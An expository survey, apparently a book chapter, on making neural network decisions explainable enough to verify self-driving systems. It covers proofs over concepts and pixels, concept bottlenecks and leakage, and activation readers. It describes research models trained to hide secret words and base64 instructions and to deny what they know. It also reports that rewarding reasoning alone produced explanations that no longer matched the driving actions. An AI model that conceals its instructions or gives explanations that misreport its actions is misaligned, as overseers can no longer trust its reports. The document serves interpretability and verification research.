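A rule for a system that takes camera images is hard to write down because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Engineers could instead write the rule in terms of concepts found in a layer's activations, for example "if 'person ahead' is present, the braking score is positive". If the later layers are simple enough, the engineers can prove the rule for all activations of that layer at once.

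In a small invented example, a layer has two neurons, and neither activation can be negative. "Person ahead" counts as present when $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 \ge 1.5$, and the braking score is $a_1 + a_2 - 1.4$. With the concept present, the lowest possible score is 0.475, at $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1.875$. That is above zero, so the car always brakes when the concept is present. This calculation covers infinitely many pairs of activations without any tests.

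In the fog example, however, the network stopped for a pedestrian 100 times while "person ahead" was off. The rule does not cover those runs, because its condition was never met, and it would still hold if the car had driven straight on. For the rule to guarantee a stop for every pedestrian, engineers would also have to show that the concept is on whenever a pedestrian is present, which again requires labeled pictures.

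In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal and colleagues (2024) developed a language for writing such rules and a way to check them formally. They learned a map between the internal vectors of an image classifier and those of CLIP, a model that already connects pictures with words, rather than training a probe for each concept. They demonstrated the method on a ResNet, a realistic and widely used type of network. However, the proof covers concepts only as the map represents them, so if the map puts "wheels" in slightly the wrong place, the proved rule is about something slightly different from wheels.

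### Proving which pixels are enough

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, run their proofs on the network itself. The simple thing that people get to read is a set of pixels from one picture, which the program has proved to be sufficient for the network's answer. Let $x$ be the picture, $A$ the pixels in the explanation and $B$ all the others. The explanation is valid if, for every altered picture $x'$ that is identical to $x$ in $A$,

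$$\max_{i \in B} |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

In other words, the pixels in $B$ can all change by up to $\epsilon$, in any combination, and the answer stays the same.

The program starts with an empty $B$ and goes through the pixels one at a time, beginning with those that seem to affect the answer least. For each pixel, it uses the verification tool Marabou to check whether changes to that pixel and those already in $B$ could together alter the answer. If not, the program adds the pixel to $B$. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to the explanation and saves the altered picture that changed the answer. In the paper's nine-pixel example, the fourth, fifth and eighth pixels form the explanation and the other six can vary.

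The main network for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of ten neurons each and was right 92% of the time. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, an explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds to compute. Explaining a small convolutional network's answers for ten kinds of traffic sign took 854 seconds per picture, even with $\epsilon$ at only 0.5%. Anchors, an earlier method without proofs, took 13 seconds per digit and 26 per sign. But when the researchers overlaid each of its explanations with 1,000 other pictures, the network's answer stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs.

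Larger networks need a faster check that sometimes gives no definite answer. The explanations remain valid but are larger than necessary, because the program has to keep any pixel it cannot show to be irrelevant. Wu and colleagues used this check on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units. Each picture took 8,770 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours.

The researchers also tried a version of TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network, which estimates the distance from the centreline. The explanations included the centreline, as one would hope, and in some pictures an empty patch of tarmac at the bottom. The researchers think the network needs that patch to rule out the line being there.

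An engineer could run the same program on a fog picture and find that every pixel of the pedestrian is in $B$. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the proof covers only slight changes in those pixels. Removing the pedestrian is a much larger change, so the car may still have stopped because of the pedestrian. Raising $\epsilon$ extends the proof to larger changes but leaves fewer pixels free to vary. Each proof applies to only one picture, so the engineer would need a separate proof for every fog picture.

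Hollander had already noticed that explanations consisting only of parts of the input are less useful for verification because they don't produce any concepts. They do avoid one source of error, since they don't depend on concepts that people supply. A set of pixels can help engineers debug one decision, but it gives them no named state to add to a coverage table.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

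Researchers who have worked out how a network computes its answers can use that knowledge to prove something about its behavior on every input. One example is a small transformer that reads four numbers, each from 0 to 63, and outputs the largest. The simplest way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This is feasible, but each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

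Suppose someone has found that the network works by giving larger numbers more attention and then copying the number that gets the most. Attention is how heavily a transformer draws on each item it has read. A program can check that the larger number in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers gets more attention by a sufficient margin, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. It must then bound the effect of everything else in the network. If that effect is always too small to change the answer, the network is right on all 16.8 million inputs.

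In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained on this task. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs with different random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The proof therefore also tests the explanation. A wrong description in words can still sound plausible, but a proof based on a wrong explanation has to allow for a large error from the parts of the network the explanation doesn't cover, so the accuracy it guarantees is low.

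The main obstacle they identify is error without structure. The proof has to use a worst-case bound for everything the explanation leaves out, and these bounds add up. If ten leftover terms can each shift an output by 0.2, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 2. If the right answer is ahead by only 1.5, the proof fails for that input, even if the ten terms almost cancel out whenever the network runs. A network that drives a car has far more leftover terms than one that picks the largest of four numbers.

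## A second model trained on human descriptions

An exporter avoids the problem of leftover terms because it isn't used to prove anything about the network. It only has to output something people can read, so engineers can run one beside a driving network of any size. The easiest kind to build is trained on human-written descriptions of the network's inputs.

### Sentences about birds

In 2016, Hollander gave the example of a system that explains the classification of wild birds, an application that DARPA's announcement had mentioned as a possible early direction. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) started from 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. Each photograph came with five sentences that people had written about the bird, mentioning features such as a cone-shaped beak and a black face patch.

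A finished classifier, right 84% of the time, processes the photograph first. A sentence generator then receives the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer, together with the name of the predicted species, and produces a sentence one word at a time. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_0, \dots, w_t, I, C) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[p(C \mid \tilde w)\big]$$

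where $I$ is the photograph, $C$ the species, $w_0, w_1, \dots$ the words of a human sentence and $\tilde w$ a sentence from the generator. The first term makes the generator imitate what people wrote. The second rewards it when a separate text classifier can work out the species from the sentence alone. A large white-necked bird on the water could be a western grebe or a Laysan albatross, so this reward favours mentioning the grebe's red eye.

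Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system generated for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 3.11 for a version that only described the picture. This preference was mild, since the average rank across five versions is 3. The other measures compared the generated sentences with human ones, and none of the measures compared them with what the classifier had used.

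Hollander, writing for Foretellix, objected that the classifier might have labelled the bird an albatross because it was over water. The explanation could never include this, because the people who wrote the descriptions had instructions to ignore the surroundings. The classifier might also have relied on a pattern of colours on the wing for which there are no words.

The generator receives the classifier's activations, so it is not quite the separate system he understood it to be. But his objection still holds, because even if those activations contain information about water, training gives the generator no reason to use it when no human sentence mentions water. Hendricks and colleagues openly distinguish introspection, which explains how a model reached its output, from justification, which explains why the output fits the visible evidence. They chose justification as more useful to non-experts.

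In one experiment, they gave the generator photographs of a Baltimore oriole and a cliff swallow but labelled both "painted bunting", a very colourful bird. The sentences then included colours that were not in the pictures. This should worry testers, because when a classifier gets a bird wrong, the explanation may invent evidence for the wrong answer, and wrong answers are the ones engineers most need to understand.

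### Forcing the decision through human terms

Hollander describes two designs for a car. Running a scene describer in parallel with the driving network leaves the driving as good as before, but the description plays no part in the decision. Splitting the network in two makes the description part of the decision, because the second half acts on what the first half describes. Any information the description has no terms for is then lost. For example, a message with a pedestrian's distance, speed and angle leaves out that she is looking at her phone. Hollander observed that developers already connect modules in human terms while prototyping, because they need to see what passes between them.

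Concept bottleneck models are the split design in miniature, and they give an idea of what it costs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer of a network so that it has one neuron for each concept on a list, and train each neuron to match its concept. The prediction is

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the picture $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into an answer. They tried this on the same bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The x-ray task was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

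| Training | Wrong species | Typical error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| $f$ and $g$ together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| $f$ on the true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| $g$ first, then $f$ on its scores | 24.3% | 0.418 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on x-rays, where radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade. It made the bird classifier worse by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Driving has no agreed list of concepts that determines every decision, so the bird result is probably the better guide to how a driving model would perform, and the loss may be larger.

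In return, engineers get states they can read and change. The bird concepts were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% for probes on the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, which shows that the later layers respond to those concepts.

Koh and colleagues also built a test case similar to Hollander's albatross. They cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, and then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, which shows that networks will use the background if it predicts the species in training. The bottleneck models did better but still got 48% to 50% wrong, so basing their predictions on named concepts did not stop the background from affecting them.

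### What leaks through the bottleneck

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to its name. Suppose "person ahead" scores 0.97 on dry roads and 0.93 on wet ones. The second half of the network could learn to brake earlier at 0.93. Engineers who log the concept as on or off would see "on" both times and miss that the decision depended on the wet road.

Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an example with handwritten digits in which a model reaches high accuracy from two concepts that should be of little use, because the exact scores preserve some of the structure of the picture. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

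$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $c$ is the set of on-or-off concepts, $\hat c$ is the set of exact scores, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the right answer $y$. Suppose that knowing "person ahead" is on leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about whether the car should brake. If also knowing the exact score reduces that to 0.3 bits, the leakage is 0.2 bits.

Passing on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept stops this kind of leakage, but loses whatever the exact score contributed. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training method, which makes each neuron predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, one neuron could encode the entire image. They penalize any variation in the neuron's value that the concept doesn't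 explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, so wet and dry roads would give nearly the same value.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task and, as its title suggests, argues in favour of leakage. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the model may be accurate only because of leaked information. A verification engineer would still count leakage as a fault, because the log leaves out some of what the decision depended on.

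Leaked information may also go unused. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on pictures of robots after leaving a necessary concept, the shape of the robot's feet, off the list. A probe could recover the shape from one design with 99% accuracy, but that design made little use of it.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a sentence as the bottleneck, giving a text classifier only a caption of the picture. For the 20 classes with the most mistakes, the researchers added to each caption one concept typical of the correct class. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The classifier evidently uses the caption, but the size of the gain is weak evidence about words missing from the captions, because the added concept hinted at the answer.

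### Finding the missing word

Hollander also proposed a way to improve a describer that runs in parallel. Engineers measure how well its descriptions predict the network's decisions, and when the error is too large, they ask people to guess which words would reduce it. His example of a missing term was again that the bird is over water.

Here is how that might go, with invented numbers. A classifier sorts 1,000 photographs into "albatross" and "other". The descriptions say whether the bird has a hooked yellow beak but say nothing about the background:

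| Hooked yellow beak | Over water | Photographs | Classified as albatross |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 400 | 380 |
| yes | no | 100 | 20 |
| no | yes | 100 | 65 |
| no | no | 400 | 15 |

1. The engineers predict the classifier's answer from the beak alone. "Albatross if the beak is hooked and yellow" agrees with the classifier on 820 photographs, or 82%.
2. They had set a limit of 90%, so they show people the 180 photographs where the prediction failed.
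3. Somebody notices that the birds without the beak that the classifier called albatrosses are mostly over water, and that most of the beaked birds it rejected are not.
4. The engineers add "over water" to the descriptions and predict again. Agreement rises to 910 photographs, or 91%.

The best prediction is now "albatross if it is over water", and the beak no longer matters. An explanation that mentioned only the beak would have sounded sensible and matched the classifier's answer four times out of five.

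However, 91% does not prove that the classifier uses the water. If albatrosses photographed at sea are mostly flying and birds photographed on land are mostly at rest, the classifier could be responding to spread wings, and "over water" would predict its answers just as well. To find out which feature the classifier uses, engineers have to change one and keep the other the same, for example by pasting a flying bird onto a field. They should also test the new term on new photographs, because people who try enough terms will eventually find one that fits the original photographs by chance.

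The repair loop also cannot find a missing term when the descriptions already predict well. In the fog example, suppose a describer runs beside the driving network and correctly outputs "person ahead" by day and in fog. If the car brakes every time, the description predicts its braking perfectly, and the engineers have no reason to look for a missing term such as "large grey area". They would need runs with fog and no pedestrian. If the car brakes there too, the prediction fails and they can start looking. The repair loop therefore depends on good functional coverage.

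### Reasons from the driver's seat

DARPA's programme also funded an attempt to explain a driving network in words. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. They consider rationalisations good enough to help passengers accept a car, but less helpful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

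Their driving network gives each region of the camera picture an attention weight, which sets how much that region contributes to the prediction of speed and direction. A second network then produces a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They built it in three versions:

- The first version uses the driving network's attention weights directly.
- The second has its own weights, with a penalty for differing from the driving network's.
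- The third has its own weights and no such penalty, so it produces rationalisations.

All three also receive the driving network's output, so even the rationalising version has information about what the car is about to do.

The researchers collected 77 hours of driving video for training. They asked online workers to imagine being driving instructors and describe what each driver was doing and why. They admit that these descriptions are observers' rationalisations, and that nobody can collect true explanations for a network.

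Judges then assessed whether the explanations for 250 stretches of video suited the scene. They accepted 66.0% from the version with a penalty, 64.0% of the rationalisations, and 62.4% from the version that shared the driving network's attention exactly. The top two differ by only five stretches, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the exact version scored lowest because the driving network attends to places where a stop sign could be, which may interfere with the network that produces the sentences. If so, rating explanations by how well they suit the scene can lower the scores of those that follow the driving network closely.

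### Written reasoning in current driving models

In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) reports that verification is mostly black-box now that one network may do most of the driving. Developers add human-readable outputs, but he calls them "suspect".

For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo model processes camera images, writes a short explanation, and then plans the car's path for the next six seconds (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). Its training set has 700,000 video clips with such explanations. Human annotators first listed possible causes using only the two seconds before a decision, so that they couldn't cite something that hadn't happened yet. They then watched the next six seconds to identify the decision. Language models such as GPT-5 labeled most of the clips in a similar way. As in Kim and colleagues' data, each label is an observer's account of why a car did something.

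The written explanations use a fixed list of decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes. NVIDIA criticises earlier datasets for phrases such as telling the car to be cautious, which don't commit it to any action. A fixed list also makes it possible to check automatically whether the text and the action agree:

1. A program converts the planned path into basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left".
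2. It extracts the intended behaviour from the text.
3. It gives a score of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. Otherwise, or if it can't interpret the text, the score is 0.

NVIDIA used this score, averaged over many scenes, to compare several ways of training a small version of the model. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation for the scene:

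| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement of text and action | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus a reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations received much higher grades but matched the car's actions less often. This is close to what Hollander feared from pseudo-explanations, and anyone who judged the model only by reading its explanations would have thought it had improved. Also rewarding agreement between explanation and action fixed most of the mismatch, but the two still differed in about one case in six.

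A high agreement score shows only that the text matches what the car does, not that it gives the right reason. If the car slows down in fog and the text describes it as yielding to a pedestrian, the score is 1, even if the car is slowing because of a grey patch.

The text is not a bottleneck either, because the part of Alpamayo that plans the path uses the stored internal vectors for the images and the prompt as well as those for the text, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes. Koh and colleagues had discussed this kind of side channel as a way to cope with an incomplete list of concepts, but warned that engineers then can't cleanly change one concept, because the side channel may carry the same information. In Alpamayo, information about the pedestrian could reach the planner from the images even if the text never mentioned her.

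Training on explanations seemed to improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a model trained only on paths. But this doesn't show that the planner follows the text, because learning to produce explanations may have improved the internal vectors that the planner uses. Producing about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds per decision, so there isn't time for a much more detailed explanation.

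### Whether pseudo-explanations help testers

Hollander accepted that a false explanation is dangerous when people need to know why a system made a critical decision. But he thought verification could probably use pseudo-explanations for coverage, checking and debugging. His case is strong for functional coverage, because a recording from a real road, unlike a simulator run, doesn't come with a list of what is in the scene, such as a pedestrian in the fog. A model trained on human descriptions can supply that list. In his 2025 slides, he reports growing interest in models that recognise situations that are hard to define by rules, such as "pedestrian hesitates".

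People would still have to decide which situations to count. In Foretellix's *Where Machine Learning meets rule-based verification*, Hollander argues that regulators will insist on requirements, coverage definitions and checks written by people. Alpamayo's fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions would suit this purpose. Either kind of decision may also be absent, so there are 8 × 9 = 72 combinations to count, although some, such as stopping at a red light while overtaking, may never occur.

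A describer whose only input is the view of the road doesn't help with internal-state coverage, however accurate it is. If it were perfect, the crossing would only repeat the list of scenarios. Any other pattern would come from the describer's errors and would not be evidence about the driving network.

The describer is partly useful for checking the driving network. Engineers can flag every recording in which the describer outputs "person ahead" and the car doesn't slow down. Suppose that in 10,000 recordings the car fails to slow down for five people, and the describer detects all five but also raises 100 false alarms. Somebody then has to watch 105 recordings instead of 10,000, which saves a lot of work even though the describer has no information about the driving network. This method works less well if the same company trained both networks on the same roads, because they may then miss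 the same people.

In debugging, a pseudo-explanation can waste more effort than it saves. Descriptions can help engineers sort thousands of failures into groups, such as those near roadworks. But an engineer who wrongly believes that the classifier recognised the albatross by its beak will collect more pictures of beaks and retrain the classifier, which will still depend on water.

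## A second model trained to read activations

The bird describer received the classifier's activations but learned mainly to imitate human sentences. Researchers have since trained exporters whose only evidence is the activations. We could run one of these activation readers on the driving network in fog and ask it, "Is there a person ahead?" If nothing in the activations indicates a person, it could in principle give the answer we need for the pedestrian table, which is "no", even though somebody is standing in the road.

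Oregon State University's explanation network was an early model of this kind, but experts had to put its features into words. Later models are language models, so they can produce the descriptions themselves. Their developers tested them on other language models, so any claim about how they would work on a driving network is an extrapolation.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model represents each input token as a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. These vectors, called activations, have the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can take one from the middle of one run and insert it into another run in place of a token's vector. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) lists Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, as early methods of this kind. Neither involves additional training. An ordinary language model continues the prompt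 as if the inserted activation were a word.

The results are erratic, because a vector from a middle layer is unlike anything the model normally receives in that position. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tests a small Qwen model by averaging its activations over a scientific document, inserting the average into a prompt and asking for the document's topic. The model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt instead began "The following is a scientific abstract" and the model continued it, the text contained some information about the topic, but it collapsed into repetition in 100 of 500 cases.

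### Questions with known answers

The obvious remedy is to train the reader for the job, which requires examples with right answers. Nobody can look up what an activation means. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got round this by deciding in advance what the activations ought to contain:

1. A commercial language model writes an instruction for an assistant, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about how the assistant will behave.
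2. The target model, whose activations the reader will learn to read, processes the instruction followed by a user's message. The researchers save its activations.
3. In some of the examples, they throw away the activations for the instruction and keep only those for the user's message, or for the message and the response.
4. The reader receives the remaining activations and a question, and training adjusts it until it produces the known answer.

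Discarding the instruction's activations makes the task usefully harder, because the reader can't copy the words "talk like a pirate" and has to detect their effect on later tokens. The dataset has 16,732 examples. The reader starts as a copy of the target model, and training changes only the reader. In their conference version, Pan and colleagues describe the reader as more expressive than an ordinary probe, because it outputs sentences instead of a number or a single token.

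The answers record the instruction, which may differ from how the target model interpreted it. If the target ignored the instruction, the label is wrong. This would be a serious problem with a driving network. Engineers could easily get labels from the simulator, but it labels the fog runs "person ahead". Training on that label would teach the reader to answer "yes" whenever the activations indicate fog, so it would again be describing the road rather than the network's internal state.

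The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits LatentQA with fixing the mismatch in Patchscopes, but questions how well the learned skill generalises. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model. Other groups have trained their own readers on the same data, so the method does not depend on that release.

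### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues wanted one reader that could answer any question about a model's activations, including questions unlike those in its training. Their prompts to the reader, which they call an activation oracle, look like this:

"Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

Each question mark after the layer number is a placeholder for one activation vector, in this case three vectors that the target model computed while processing a film review. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ at each placeholder to

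$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the activation from the target model and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is a vector's length. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to length 1, stretches it to length 5 and adds it, which gives (3, 9). Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at this layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

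Matching the lengths allows the same oracle to accept vectors from any layer, and even differences between two vectors. But the oracle then gets only an activation's direction and not its length, so an activation of (0, 2) would give the same (3, 9). The invented probe for "person ahead", with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.5, gives 2.0 for the activation (2, 1), so the concept is present, and 0.2 for (0.2, 0.1), so it is absent. These two activations have the same direction, so the oracle receives the same vector for both. The loss is probably smaller in a real network, where one concept can weaken while the rest of the vector stays the same, which changes the direction.

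The training data has three parts, which add up to a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | What tokens came before this? | The text itself |
| Classifying text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Seven existing labeled datasets |
| Describing instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Pan and colleagues' dataset |

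The first task is the easiest to extend because it can use any text. The oracle receives the activations for a stretch of text and must predict the tokens just before or after it. The two stretches never overlap, so the oracle can't succeed just by recovering the tokens whose activations it received.

To test whether the variety of training data mattered as well as the quantity, the researchers trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first was trained only on classification and instructions. The second, with text prediction making up 60% of its examples, did better on most measures despite having fewer labeled answers. Training on the full million examples improved results further.

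Training took 10 hours on a single H100, a processor for AI work, for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours of processor time on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. That is little compute by the standards of the field, and a vehicle developer could easily afford to train a new reader for every major release.

### Secrets as a test

To find out whether an oracle reads more than the text in front of the target model, one needs a target with information that isn't in the text. Cywiński and colleagues had trained some models to keep secrets, and Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds:

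- Twenty models each have a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon". They give the user hints but never state the word, which does not appear in their training data either.
- Other models assume that the user is a man, or that the user is a woman. They answer accordingly and deny knowing the user's gender.
- A third kind receives an extra instruction in base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance, and follows it without revealing it.

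The test prompts the model to reveal its secret, and the model gives a harmless reply. The oracle then receives the activations from that exchange and one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was trained only on the original models, so its training included no activations from a model with a secret.

It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The figures for hidden instructions were 59% and 52%. It identified the assumed gender 97% of the time, though random guessing would be right about half the time.

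The oracle therefore beat every earlier method that looks inside the model, but it did not always beat methods that work from outside. The best outside method was to have the model continue the user's own message from an opening such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or exceeded the outside methods on two of the three kinds of secret. The fourth test was to identify the sort of bad advice a model had been trained to give, and the oracle did about as well as a specialised technique. Overall, it matched or exceeded the best method of any kind on three of the four tests.

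These are good research results, since 21% is far better than chance when there are thousands of possible secret words. But most of the figures are too low for verification. The oracle misses the secret word four times out of five and the hidden instruction two times out of five, so engineers could not rely on a table it filled in. It also has not been trained to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer whether or not it has found one.

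The rates also depend on which tokens' activations the oracle reads. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' data found 4.4% of the secret words from the activations of the whole exchange, and 21.6% from those of a single token at the start of the model's reply. That improvement is as large as the oracle's lead over earlier methods. On the other tasks, the whole exchange was generally better. Testers who don't know the secrets can't check which option works better, as researchers who know them can.

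Performance also depends on which layer of the target the activations come from. The researchers trained on activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target, and classification also worked on activations from a third and two thirds of the way through. Classification was much worse in the first tenth of the network. For secrets, activations from halfway through worked better than those from three quarters of the way through.

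In a harder test, designed by Millicent Li and colleagues, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, with details such as each person's favourite food, sport and board game. The target model then processed only the words "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to supply one of that person's details. This checks whether an oracle can do more than recover the input. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly.

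The oracle's errors may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions about the same facts, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. The models may have learned to reproduce the biographies without representing the facts in a form that can be read from the name alone. It is hard to know what a perfect oracle would score on this test, and the same would be true for a driving network.

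### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Both LatentQA and activation oracles need known correct answers for at least part of their training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) removes that requirement by adding another model. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have contained most of the information in it.

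Let $\mathbf{h}$ be an activation, $z$ the verbaliser's text and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's output. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the squared error is 0.08 each time, so the score is $1 - 0.08/0.5 = 0.84$.

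These formulas use only quantities from the activations and the two models, so in the fog example nobody has to decide whether the driving network noticed the pedestrian. If the activation contains "person ahead" and the text omits it, the reconstructor will tend to rebuild an activation without it, which raises the error. The error also rises if the text mentions a person and the activation contains none. The error can therefore be used to check the text against the activation, which was not possible with the simulator's labels.

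The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser is harder to train, because one can't calculate how a small change in its weights would change a choice between whole words. Instead, it produces several texts for each activation, the reconstructor scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's language from drifting too far.

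However, low error does not guarantee that the words have their usual meaning. If the verbaliser wrote "banana" for every pedestrian and the reconstructor learned the code, the error would be just as low. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they showed snippets of text and asked to list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stops. So the method does use a kind of label at the beginning, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully. The score is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the trained verbaliser's texts or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so most of the information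 seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

Of the measures in these papers, this score comes closest to showing how complete an explanation is. A score of 0.7 means that the text leaves 30% of the variation in one layer's activations unexplained. The score does not cover what the other layers compute. The unexplained part could also be disproportionately important, since a small component of the activation may determine whether the car brakes.

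The verbaliser's texts are short lists of observations. When Claude Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked to finish the couplet, it ends the next line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit several times, along with much other material, some of it false. During training, the texts became more informative on five tests where the researchers had reason to expect certain information in the activation. Some of the gains were modest, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in classifying text. The researchers point out that a language model with access to the original input would probably do well on all five, so the tests don't show that the verbaliser finds anything such a model would miss.

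The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main training took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 GPU-hours. The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. For a car making ten decisions a second, reading even one activation per decision would produce about 300,000 tokens per minute of driving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that Chalnev independently developed a verbaliser and reconstructor with much the same training. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers. This could be more useful for debugging than a description of one layer, because an engineer could see at which stage the activations stopped representing the pedestrian. It is still a proposal, with some early work behind it.

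### A countable list in the middle

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put something countable between the activations and the answer. An encoder turns each activation $\mathbf{a}$ into scores for 32,768 concepts and sets all but the 16 largest to zero. A second set of weights turns the 16 survivors back into a vector:

$$\mathbf{a}' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b})$$

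The decoder, a modified copy of the target model, gets only $\mathbf{a}'$ and a question. The encoder doesn't get the question, so it has to pick 16 concepts that will be useful for any question and can't select evidence to suit the answer.

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. The target model reads 32 tokens, the encoder processes its activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The correct answers come from the text itself, as in the oracles' largest training task. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer multiple-choice questions about what the target model has assumed about its user.

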